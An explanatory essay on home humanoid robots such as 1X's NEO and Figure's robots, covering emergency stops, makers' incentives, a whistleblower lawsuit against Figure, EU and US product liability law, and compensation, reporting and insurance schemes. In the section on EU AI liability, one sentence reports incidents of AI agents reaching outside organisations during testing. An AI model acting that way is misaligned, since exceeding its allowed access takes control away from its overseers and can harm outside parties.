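An emergency stop is harder to design for a two-legged robot than for most factory robots, which become safer when someone cuts the power. A standing humanoid without power falls over. It may first need to sit down or step away from people, which takes time and working software, so in Leveson's terms even the move to a safe state has dangers.

Safety standards have been slow to address this. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry in homes, but it came out long before anyone was selling a two-legged robot for housework. A newer project, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that have to balance actively, and its working group was still drafting it in 2025.

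The Robot Report noted that 1X was already putting a few prototypes into selected homes in 2024, while standards groups were still working on guidelines. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said at the time that "our priority is safety". The specifications on the product page don't include certification to either standard. NEO might well meet ISO 13482, but a buyer can't tell from the page.

### What the makers count

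Most of the numbers 1X publishes are about manufacturing. It has announced 10,000 orders, 17,000 motors built and a plan to make 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. It doesn't appear to have published how many chores NEO finishes without help, how many times it fails per hour of work, or how often it bumps into someone.

Figure published a more useful number in September 2026, when it said that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials, or 56%, in 30 homes near San Francisco where they hadn't trained. Modern Robotics & A.I. pointed out that nobody outside the company has tested its home demonstrations. Still, Figure probably wouldn't have disclosed a 44% failure rate if it only wanted to impress people.

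If a family asked for five chores an evening and each had a 56% chance of success, the robot would finish fewer than three on average and all five only about one evening in eighteen. An uptime guarantee wouldn't help, because a robot that is switched on and available all month has perfect uptime even if it fails at nearly half its chores. A guarantee of completed chores would be closer to what the family wants, though it would reward haste, as a throughput guarantee does in a warehouse. The success rate also doesn't measure safety, because a trial counts as a failure whether the robot stops to ask for help or drops a knife.

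1X's stated goal is to save people time. Segal reports the company's estimate that NEO could save users an average of 2.3 hours of chores a day. A subscriber would then pay about $7 for each hour saved, an excellent price for household help. Hours saved would also be a better target than hours of use, since a robot that takes all afternoon to fold the laundry would score badly. But 1X made its estimate before any customer had a NEO.

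There is less evidence that these makers pursue engagement. Neither 1X nor Figure seems to have published a target for daily use or a renewal rate. 1X's subscription, which earns money only while customers keep it, and NEO's companion features suggest some interest. In June 2026, 1X's *NEO* page advertised jokes, stories and games "for lively, natural conversations". The robot also remembers earlier conversations. But 1X says NEO responds only when appropriate, after recognising that someone is talking to it, which would make it less likely than ElliQ to start a conversation.

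Chores and conversation put people near the robot for very different amounts of time. 1X suggests that owners schedule chores and come back to a cleaner home, and a robot that works in an empty house can't hit anyone. Storytelling requires someone to be present, so a target for conversations would keep a 30 kg machine near people even when it has no physical work to do.

In November 2026 1X showed, perhaps by accident, how to avoid this. Dar Sleeper, its chief designer, shared a video of a bodiless NEO head that the factory had rejected. Someone asked it to choose a film, and it started *The Lord of the Rings* on the television. Koetsier reported that employees were already using such heads to run their homes, though 1X hasn't announced plans to sell them. A talking head raises the same worries about privacy and attachment as an Echo or ElliQ. But it can't fall on a child, so a family that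 mainly wants conversation would be physically safer with the head alone.

### Chores as training data

A third objective, data, is better documented than engagement. Segal explains that 1X chose the home because it believes varied, unpredictable households are the best place to train general-purpose robots. According to Sacra, teleoperation prevents failures when the robot meets something new, and it records what the person did, which the maker can use for training. 1X also tells customers that an expert helps NEO learn while getting the job done. Adcock has likewise said that Figure is "largely constrained by data and compute".

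Remote help is expensive for the maker. If a family requests five chores a day, or 150 a month, a robot with Figure's success rate would fail at about 65 of them. If a remote worker needs 20 minutes for each failure and costs $20 an hour, the labour comes to about $436 a month, most of 1X's $499 subscription fee. A flat fee therefore gives the maker a strong reason to make the robot better at working alone. Until it does, it also has a reason to want families to request fewer chores.

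Recordings of assisted chores change this calculation because the maker can use them for training. Each assisted chore costs the maker $6.67 in labour, so the maker gains from it only if the recording is worth more than that. Nobody can observe this value directly because, like the Echo's downstream impact, it depends on later income, in this case from future robots.

A maker that wants data has a reason to take more safety risks, because it learns little from the five-hundredth load of dishes and much more from a strange kitchen or an unfamiliar tool, where the robot is most likely to make a mistake. If it had promised reliability, it would stick to chores the robot does well. 1X can use failures too, since it trains its software on unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones. A human expert might make these attempts safer by noticing a child whom the software has missed. The maker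 can also study near misses and fix their causes, which it can't do if the robot only does easy chores.

The conflict with privacy is more direct. 1X learns nothing from a room that the owner has marked off limits, and a blurred face may hide something useful. The company deserves some credit for offering these privacy controls, since they limit the data it gets. But the pictures that leaked from iRobot's test homes were training data too. Unlike some of those testers, NEO's owners at least know that an expert will be watching during a booked session. They can't tell from the pre-order terms who might see the recordings afterwards, because privacy is covered in a separate policy, which customers accept when they order.

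1X also has business customers, whose contracts may lead it to focus on reliability again. In 2022 it agreed to supply the security company ADT with 140 units of Eve, its earlier wheeled robot, at about 500,000 Norwegian kroner a year each. It shifted its focus to homes the following year. In December 2025 it announced a plan to place up to 10,000 NEOs in companies owned by the investment firm EQT between 2026 and 2030, according to ChoZan's *NEO Home Robot*. If those companies negotiate uptime guarantees, families should also benefit from sturdier parts, since they will be using much the same robot. But it would then be harder to tell from breakdown rates what difference the guarantees had made.

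### The lawsuit against Figure

The most detailed accusation that a humanoid maker neglected safety comes from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, who sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure dismissed several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

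Gruendel alleges that the Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force in tests to fracture a human skull, according to Mike Kalil's blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. He also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, according to a summary of the filing by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. He says that Figure showed investors a safety plan and later "gutted" it, and that he warned this could mislead them. He says the company cited a "change in business direction" as the reason for firing him. He wants damages and a jury trial.

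Figure disputes this. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his allegations in court. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that, as of 6 December 2026, none of the claims had been tested at trial.

Also, the robot that Figure now hopes to put in homes is Figure 03, the successor to Figure 02. A machine strong enough for factory work can probably fracture a skull if its controls fail, so the force alone doesn't prove negligence. The claim about the safety plan is more serious because it concerns what executives did after they knew of a risk.

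If Gruendel is right, the pressure to satisfy investors and beat rivals was to blame, rather than uptime or engagement. Figure had no household customers whose use it could measure. The safety plan would have been valuable to the company while it helped raise money, and a burden afterwards.

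## Product liability: what the law makes a robot maker pay for

Unlike Gruendel, who is suing over a lost job, someone injured by a home robot would sue under product liability law. This law makes a maker pay for harm caused by a defective product, whether the maker guarantees uptime or counts daily use.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985 and will cover products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The date was 9 December in the original text, but a correction in May made it a day earlier. It applies to each machine separately, so two identical robot vacuums will fall under different rules if one reaches the shops in November 2026 and the other leaves the factory in late December.

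### Liability without fault

The new directive keeps the central idea of the old one, strict liability. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that anyone at the company was careless, so a maker that tested its robot for years still has to pay if a defect in the robot caused the damage.

Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive's recitals, or explanatory notes, add that the test is safety, not fitness for use. A robot that carries boiling water past a toddler at its usual brisk speed could therefore be defective even if every part works. A robot that freezes whenever anyone comes near is of little use, but it is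 probably not defective in this sense.

Products whose purpose is to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, are an exception. If one fails to do its job, a court must take that into account when deciding whether it is defective. A robot sold to warn forgetful people about a hot oven might qualify, in which case a breakdown could be a safety defect.

Courts must also consider how people, including children, can be expected to behave. Listing a dangerous robot's hazards in the manual doesn't make it legally safe. If toddlers can be expected to grab a robot's arm, a warning to parents to keep them away won't be enough.

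### Software and updates

The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or on a remote server, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It also covers digital services, such as a voice assistant, that a product needs for one of its functions. Internet access isn't covered, but a product that becomes unsafe when the connection drops could be defective. A teleoperated robot therefore needs a safe way to put down a hot pan if the remote expert's video freezes.

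Liability is less clear if the expert makes a mistake. The directive covers digital services built into a product but not services as such, so a court would have to decide whether steering the arm from another city counts as part of the robot.

Makers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect lies in software under their control, and control lasts as long as they can send updates. Suppose an update in 2028 makes a robot restart sooner after each protective stop, and the robot then hits someone. The maker can't avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory. Makers also lose the defence if the defect lies in behaviour that the robot learns under their control.

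A missing update can also make a maker liable. If a stranger exploits an unpatched security flaw to drive a robot into someone, the stranger's involvement doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. The directive doesn't oblige makers to provide updates, so they are liable only if the lack of one causes damage. If the maker sent a fix and the owner negligently didn't install it, a court can reduce the owner's compensation.

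The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. That is much longer than most warranties last. A maker that stops issuing updates after three years, but could still send them, may face claims for another seven.

### Which harms count

Victims can claim for death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The recitals describe psychological damage as certified damage that affects the victim's general health and could require treatment, so ordinary sadness over a broken robot wouldn't count.

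Victims can also claim for damaged property, but not for the defective product itself. If a robot's battery sets fire to a kitchen, this law makes the maker pay for the kitchen but not the robot. Under the old rules, victims had to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves, but the new rules drop that deduction (Januschewsky, 2026). Consumers can now claim for lost data too (Nicolas, 2026).

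Unlike the loss of data, a breach of privacy doesn't trigger product liability by itself, so the people in iRobot's leaked test pictures would have to rely on data protection law. Purely financial losses don't trigger it either. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any losses themselves. The directive wouldn't help those customers recover the money from the agent's maker.

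### Who has the evidence?

A family can't read a robot's software, and the maker may hold the only record of an accident. If a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. That could include test results, records of similar accidents and perhaps internal messages about a usage target. The maker may also have to compile new documents from its data. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

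The court presumes that the product was defective if the maker doesn't hand over the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction, such as a robot suddenly throwing a pan across the room, caused the damage. If the case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

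A maker can't contract out of liability under the directive, and governments can't cap the total. If 1X repeated the liability cap from its pre-order terms in a European sales contract, the cap wouldn't protect it against an injury claim under the directive.

### Countries that will miss the deadline

EU countries have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. By August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

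Germany has since updated its product liability law. Its parliament scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). Austria ended its public consultation on 12 November, but Januschewsky found that its government still hadn't sent parliament a bill five days before the deadline.

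The delay affects victims because a directive binds governments, and people generally can't use it against a private company until their country has adopted it. Someone injured by a new robot in a country that has missed the deadline will have to rely mainly on the older national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive where they can, or sue the government for being late.

The rules will also differ somewhat between countries that have adopted them. Makers can normally defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland will continue to deny them that defence. Finland and Sweden have also drafted rules that make it easier to presume a defect in complex cases, and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

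### Does Europe need another law for AI?

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier to sue people and companies whose careless use of AI caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes how the European Parliament split over reviving it in October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, said that when a phone charger explodes, "we call it cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act.

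The charger comparison is a weaker argument for home robots than it seems, because the new directive already treats a robot and its software much like a charger. A stronger argument for another law is that products can cause harm before they go on sale. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents in which AI agents reached outside organisations during testing have intensified the debate. Robot makers also test their products in real homes. A robot in a paid tester's kitchen may already count as "put into service" and so fall under the directive, but its maker would probably dispute that.

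### American law: design, warnings and bargains

The United States has no single product liability statute. State courts developed most of the law, and one of its founding cases involved a home machine. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), California's highest court upheld an award to a man hit in the head by a piece of wood thrown from his combined saw, drill and lathe. The court held the manufacturer strictly liable, and most other states later adopted some version of the rule.

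The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the case law, distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a badly tightened joint. A design defect affects every unit. A failure to warn means the product lacked instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

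Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects. To prove a design defect under the Restatement, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The court must therefore weigh costs against benefits, much as it would when deciding whether the maker was careless. Some states also let juries consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which is closer to the European test.

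A warning doesn't automatically excuse a bad design. If a $40 guard would keep fingers out of a joint, a maker that uses only a warning sticker may still be liable. American courts also generally refuse to enforce contract terms that limit a maker's liability for injuring consumers, so a cap equal to the deposit would probably fail there too.

If a product doesn't work, the buyer has to rely on the contract. In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case about supertankers whose turbines had broken down, the US Supreme Court reasoned that when a product damages only itself, the buyer has lost the benefit of a bargain, and buyers can negotiate a warranty against that loss. Most states apply a similar rule, even to consumers with much less bargaining power than a shipping company.

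### Can designing for use be a defect?

How often a robot speaks is a design choice, like the strength of its grip. American courts have only recently begun to consider whether a product can be unreasonably dangerous because its maker designed it to hold people's attention.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She argued that the app's design had drawn him into a harmful dependence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US constitution. The parties agreed to settle in January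 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective, and no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

The social media cases have gone further. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a woman who said she had become addicted as a child. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that her lawyers focused on design features such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos. This was a way around Section 230, the provision of American law that largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

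That verdict was based on negligence, although it is often described as a finding that the apps were defective. In 2023 the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had dismissed the product liability claims and let the negligence claims continue. A federal judge with a parallel group of cases considered each feature separately. She let some product liability claims proceed, including one about weak parental controls, but ruled that Section 230 blocked the claim about endless feeds. American courts therefore agree that people may sue the designers of addictive features, but disagree about which claims they can bring.

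| Case | Result | Sum | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Settled before trial | Not public | Over, with no ruling on whether the app was defective |
| First Los Angeles trial | Jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, March 2026 | $6 million, half of it punitive | Judge refused a new trial in June; Meta appealed in July and YouTube planned to |
| New Mexico, harm to children | Jury found against Meta, March 2026 | $375 million | Meta said it would appeal |
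| US states against Meta | Settled, August 2026 | $17–18 billion | Meta agreed to change its apps for teenagers |
| Second Los Angeles trial | Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled with both teenagers | Not reported | On 30 October, due to continue against Snap alone |
| New Mexico, privacy and hate speech | Judge ordered a penalty, October 2026 | $25 billion | Meta said it would appeal |

The two figures for the states' settlement come from different reports. In August, PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported $17 billion for 47 states. In October, a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), reported up to $18 billion for nearly every state and territory.

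State governments won the largest sums by suing on behalf of the public, so these aren't product liability awards. The $25 billion penalty was for misleading Facebook users about privacy and hate speech. Private claims have produced one verdict of $6 million, now under appeal, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. Claims Journal reported that two more of the teenagers chosen for early trials had settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen had settled with every company.

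A robot maker would have fewer defences than Meta. A robot is plainly a product, and Section 230 was written for content other people post, so it fits poorly with sentences the maker's own software writes. The maker could still make its best argument, that the child's problems had other causes. Meta made the same point after the Los Angeles verdict, when it called teenage mental health "profoundly complex".

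### Hot oil, three idle weeks and a dependent child

If the kitchen robot spills hot oil on a four-year-old in Europe, the child can claim for the injury. If the gripper suddenly opened, the family can call that an obvious malfunction, and the maker has to prove otherwise. If the robot worked as designed and the child ran into it, the claim depends on whether the public can expect a family robot to keep hot oil away from running children.

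A court would probably say yes, since children's foreseeable behaviour counts. The parents may also have been careless, but the directive reduces compensation only for the fault of the victim or of someone the victim is responsible for. A four-year-old isn't responsible for a parent, so the maker would apparently owe the child the full amount, though national law might let the maker recover a share from the parents.

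In the United States, the family's lawyer would have to propose a better design, such as a robot that won't lift hot oil while anyone is within two metres. The maker would reply that such a robot could hardly ever cook in a family kitchen. A jury would weigh these arguments, and in many states it could also assign part of the blame to the parents.

If a failed motor leaves the robot idle for three weeks, but nobody is hurt and nothing else breaks, the family has no product liability claim in Europe or the United States. On a $499 monthly subscription, the family has lost about $349 of service, and whether it gets that back depends on the contract and on warranty law. A product liability claim becomes possible if the failure leads to an injury, for example because the robot was supposed to warn someone about the oven.

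A child who becomes clinically dependent on a robot has the hardest case. In Europe the family would first need a diagnosis. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder and a residual category for other addictive behaviours, but no specific diagnosis for dependence on a robot. Depression or an anxiety disorder would be easier to certify. The family would then have to show that the robot was less safe than the public can expect and that it caused the illness. Disclosure of the maker's internal documents could help a great deal, because a message telling engineers to make it harder to say goodbye to the robot would be strong evidence.

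An American family could argue negligence, as in Los Angeles, or defective design, as in *Garcia*. Many states restrict claims for psychological harm without physical injury, and the maker would argue that something else caused the harm. Both sides might cite research such as the Qrobot trial, the family for the fall in social motivation and the maker for the fall in anxiety.

| Event | European directive | American law |
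|---|---|---|
| Hot oil on a child | Strong claim | Strong claim if a part failed; otherwise depends on a safer design |
| Three idle weeks | No claim | No claim |
| Clinical dependence | Possible with a diagnosis; cause hard to prove | Possible, but the law is unsettled |

### When a $40 redesign pays

Suppose a redesign adds $40 to the cost of each robot and cuts the chance that it injures someone during its life from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. Damages average $100,000 per injury. If every victim recovers them in full, the redesign saves the maker

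(1/1,000 − 1/5,000) × $100,000 = $80

per robot, twice what it costs. If only a share r of victims recover, the maker's net gain is

80r − 40

dollars per robot, which is zero when r is one half.

| Victims who recover | Damages avoided per robot | Maker's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| All | $80 | $40 |
| Three quarters | $60 | $20 |
| Half | $40 | $0 |
| One fifth | $16 | −$24 |

The redesign prevents the same harm in every row. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, it costs $400,000 and prevents eight injuries that would cause a total of $800,000 in harm. But if only one victim in five recovers damages, a maker that cares only about money will leave the redesign out.

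Victims of a defective product may get no compensation, for example because they blame themselves, never suspect a defect, or can't find a lawyer to take a small claim. *Compensation for Accidental Injuries in the United States* (Hensler and colleagues, 1991), a large survey by the research organisation RAND, found that only about one injured person in ten tried to claim from whoever might be liable. Most accidents aren't caused by a defective product, so the share who try is presumably higher among people with a good claim, but it could easily be below half.

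The maker may also go bankrupt before it pays. If 60% of victims would win but there's a one-in-five chance that the maker is bankrupt by then, a victim's chance of compensation falls to 48%, and the redesign costs the maker more than it saves. The directive lets governments set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent makers, but doesn't require them to. Liability insurance would compensate victims, but it encourages the maker to build a safer robot only if the insurer charges less to cover one.

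Other costs make the redesign worthwhile at lower recovery rates. If each successful claim also costs the maker $50,000 in legal fees, the redesign breaks even when a third of victims recover. If punitive damages also double the award, as in the first Los Angeles trial, the break-even share falls to a fifth. Europe's rules on disclosure and presumptions raise r, the share of victims who recover, by helping more of them win.

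### A price on harm, not a target

Liability can counteract a maker's temptation to compromise safety to meet an uptime contract. In the warehouse example, the maker could avoid a $2,000 monthly credit by restarting its robots 2.5 seconds sooner after each safety stop. If each injury costs the maker $100,000, the change loses money once it causes more than one extra injury every 50 months. If only half of victims receive compensation, the threshold is one every 25 months, so the maker could still profit from a change that injures someone every three years.

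The same arithmetic applies to engagement. Raising a family's time near a robot from one hour a day to three adds 730 hours a year. At one injury per 100,000 hours and $100,000 per injury, if every victim recovers damages, the extra exposure costs the maker $730 a year. That is about $61 a month, or 12% of a $499 monthly subscription. If only one victim in ten recovers damages, the cost falls to about $6 a month, which a manager with a usage target would hardly notice.

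Having to pay damages for injuries increases the financial return on safety work, whether a maker is pursuing reliability or engagement. But damages don't reward the maker for fixing an idle robot or help it decide how often the robot should talk. The company therefore still needs another measure of success, and liability only makes some ways of pursuing it more expensive.

Lawsuits can eventually change an engagement-driven design. Meta agreed to alter its apps for teenagers, but only after years of litigation involving thousands of plaintiffs. A start-up with a few thousand robots might go out of business long before anyone noticed a pattern of harm.

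### Would liability keep useful robots off the market?

A maker that pays for every injury has to raise its prices and may decide not to sell at all. Some people would then go without a robot that could have helped them live at home, and the law wouldn't count this as damage.

Small aircraft are the usual example of product liability hurting an industry. American makers delivered nearly 18,000 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making its small piston aircraft in 1986 and blamed lawsuits. It resumed production after Congress barred most claims over aircraft more than 18 years old. Recessions and a glut of used planes also hurt sales, so liability can't explain the whole decline.

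Medical implants provide cleaner evidence. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. Large suppliers then became reluctant to sell to implant makers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patents for the affected implants fell greatly compared with patents for other medical devices. Home robots also depend on big suppliers of chips, batteries and software, which might decide that a small robotics market isn't worth the liability risk.

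Liability can encourage innovation too, because a safer design saves the maker money. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that American manufacturers with low or moderate liability costs spent more on research as those costs rose. Liability reduced research spending only when its costs were very high. Neither study covers robots, and nobody yet knows which range the liability costs of home humanoids will fall into.

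A different criticism is that liability does little for safety. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that for widely sold products, regulation and the fear of losing customers already make companies careful, while legal costs consume much of what defendants pay. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, even found that accidents became about 14% less likely once small aircraft were too old for their makers to be sued. Owners apparently took more care, for instance by flying less at night.

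These arguments are weaker for home robots. Safety standards for humanoids are unfinished, and rare injuries won't drive many customers away. A pilot who can no longer sue can reduce the risk by canceling a night flight, but a four-year-old can't take more care around hot oil. Strict liability is therefore easier to justify for robots in family homes than for products with experienced users and established regulators, as long as damages aren't high enough to make suppliers leave the market.

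## Proposals to hold makers to outcomes

Outcome-based accountability means judging and charging a maker by what its products do to people, whatever procedures the maker followed. For example, a regulator would count the people a robot's arm hurts and charge the company for their injuries, rather than tell it how to pad the arm. This applies the principle behind lawsuits more widely, since a lawsuit makes a maker pay only if the victim suspects a defect, finds a lawyer and wins.

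Governments already have similar schemes for broadband, cars and workplaces. Most of them predate home robots, so the evidence on how they would work in a home is indirect.

### Money back without asking

British broadband providers often have to compensate households that lose their connection. Under a scheme overseen by the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, a customer who reports a loss of service gets £10.34 if the provider hasn't fixed it after two full working days, and another £10.34 for each further full day. The customer also gets £32.31 if an engineer misses an appointment, and £6.46 for each day that the start of a new service is delayed. Customers don't have to claim the money for a lost connection, which normally appears as a credit on the bill within 30 days of the repair. Providers generally owe it even if a storm or a strike caused the fault.

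The UK's automatic compensation scheme for landline and broadband customers is voluntary. Ofcom could have imposed its own rules but accepted the industry's offer, which it expected to cover nine in ten of those customers. ISPreview's *Ofcom Raise UK Consumer Compensation Payments for Broadband ISP Woes* (2026) notes that the scheme began in April 2019, when providers paid £8 a day for a slow repair. Ofcom's *Automatic Compensation* predicted that the payments would "create incentives on providers to improve the service quality they deliver". No published study seems to show whether they did. Such a study would be hard to do because most of the big providers joined at about the same time, leaving few others to compare them with.

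If a subscriber's NEO broke on a Monday and worked again on Saturday, 1X would owe three payments under Ofcom's timetable: the first at the end of Wednesday, then one each for Thursday and Friday. For a household that pays £30 a month for broadband, each payment is about a third of the monthly bill. A third of NEO's $499 monthly subscription is roughly $170, so 1X would pay about $500 for the breakdown, six times the proportional refund of $83. If 10,000 subscribers each had one such breakdown a year, 1X would pay about $5 million a year.

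That gives makers a strong incentive to repair robots quickly, but a weaker one to prevent breakdowns. The owner of a robot that fails every week but is repaired within two days each time would get no compensation. The *Industry code of practice for automatic compensation* (2024) also provides compensation for slow repairs only after a "Total Loss of Service", so the owner of a robot that can't lift a plate but can still talk wouldn't qualify.

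The scheme also excludes faults caused by equipment or activity in the customer's home, and this exclusion would cause more trouble. It is reasonable for broadband, because most of the network is outside the home. But a home robot does all its work indoors, so its maker could blame almost any breakdown on something in the home, such as stairs or a pet.

Automatic payments don't directly improve safety, and a deadline could harm it. A technician facing a Wednesday night deadline has a reason to switch a robot back on without knowing why its arm jerked on Monday. A rule for robots could let the maker stop the payments by lending the family another robot during the investigation.

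### Reporting crashes, and reporting falls

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required named companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must report a crash that caused an injury or property damage above a set threshold if a self-driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. For driver assistance systems, which need an attentive human, the crash must be more serious, for example one that sets off an air bag or sends someone to hospital. Companies must report the worst crashes within five days and the rest monthly, even if they dispute what happened.

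The order has had some effect. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's early reports left out the dragging, and NHTSA later made the company pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. But the agency could catch the omission because the crash happened on a city street and there was video of it.

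The case for treating home robots the same way is that, like cars, they are mobile machines whose software changes after sale, and a hazard found in one home probably exists in thousands. American makers must already tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if they learn of a possible defect that could seriously injure someone. Since December 2024, EU law has required manufacturers to report accidents in which a consumer product killed or seriously harmed someone. The American duty depends on the maker judging that its product may be defective, so a maker that thinks a toddler was at fault for an accident may see nothing to report. NHTSA's order requires a report regardless of fault.

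Copying the order exactly would be a mistake, because NHTSA doesn't collect the number of vehicles in use or the miles they travel, so its crash counts can't show which company's vehicles crash more often. Under a version for robots, makers should at least report how many hours their robots work near people.

NHTSA warns that manufacturers of driver assistance systems may never hear of a crash unless the owner tells them, because most of these systems are in privately owned cars. A company whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than its rivals because it knows about more of them. Home robot makers could differ in the same way, so the maker that reports more failures might not have the less reliable robots.

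| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours near people | 4 million | 1 million |
| Actual injuries | 40 | 20 |
| Share the maker hears about | 90% | 30% |
| Reported injuries | 36 | 6 |
| Reported injuries per million hours | 9 | 6 |
| Actual injuries per million hours | 10 | 20 |

Maker B's robots are twice as dangerous, but they look safer even after the regulator adjusts for hours.

Regulators can also narrow what makers must report. The latest version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order, from 2025, no longer covers crashes in which a car with driver assistance had to be towed but nothing worse happened. NHTSA said it aimed to remove unnecessary burdens while keeping the safety benefits. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* objected that the department should have strengthened the programme.

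### Injuries behind a front door

Underreporting would probably be worse in homes than on roads. A car crash tends to leave a damaged vehicle and often a police report, while a robot that bruises a child may leave no record at all. Parents may keep quiet because they blame themselves or worry about what a doctor will think. The injured person may also be a cleaner or a grandparent who has no account with the maker and doesn't know whom to tell.

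Robots could report incidents themselves, but this would mean more monitoring of the people they work for. A rule that made makers responsible for every injury in the home would give them a strong justification for keeping the cameras on, and the footage can leak, as iRobot's test pictures did. A rule that counted only the injuries a maker knew about would reward Maker B for not looking for injuries.

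One compromise is a small recorder inside the robot, like those in many cars, that saves the last half minute of joint positions and forces whenever the robot hits something or falls. It doesn't need to record pictures or sound, and the data could stay in the robot until the family chose to release it. The recorder would show how hard the arm hit something, but often not what it hit.

Hospital records are another source of injury data. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has long estimated injuries from household products using records from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals, roughly 2% of the total. This method requires no monitoring in the home, but it misses rare events. The hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots that injured 37 people a year would add, on average, less than one case a year to the sample, even if every victim went to hospital. A million robots with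 the same injury rate would add about 74 cases a year, enough to notice.

### Insurance priced on claims

A government could also forbid companies to sell home robots without insurance against injuries the robots cause. Victims would receive compensation even if the maker had gone bankrupt. The precedent is car insurance, which Britain has required since 1930. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer must pay when an insured car injures someone while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

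The effect of compulsory insurance on safety depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Under American workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work, larger employers pay higher premiums if their own workers claim more. Moore and Viscusi estimated in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989) that deaths at work would be more than a fifth higher without it. By contrast, Cohen and Dehejia found in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004) that as compulsory motor insurance reduced the number of uninsured drivers in American states, traffic deaths rose, apparently because insured drivers took less care.

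A robot maker that paid a flat premium would be in the position of those drivers. An insurer can avoid this by basing the premium partly on the maker's own record:

premium = Z × maker's own claims + (1 − Z) × industry average

where Z, which actuaries call credibility, runs from 0 for a record too short to mean anything to 1 for one that needs no help from the average. A traditional rule sets Z at √(n ÷ 1,082), where n is the number of claims the insurer would expect. At 1,082 claims, the count has a 90% chance of falling within 5% of its long-run average.

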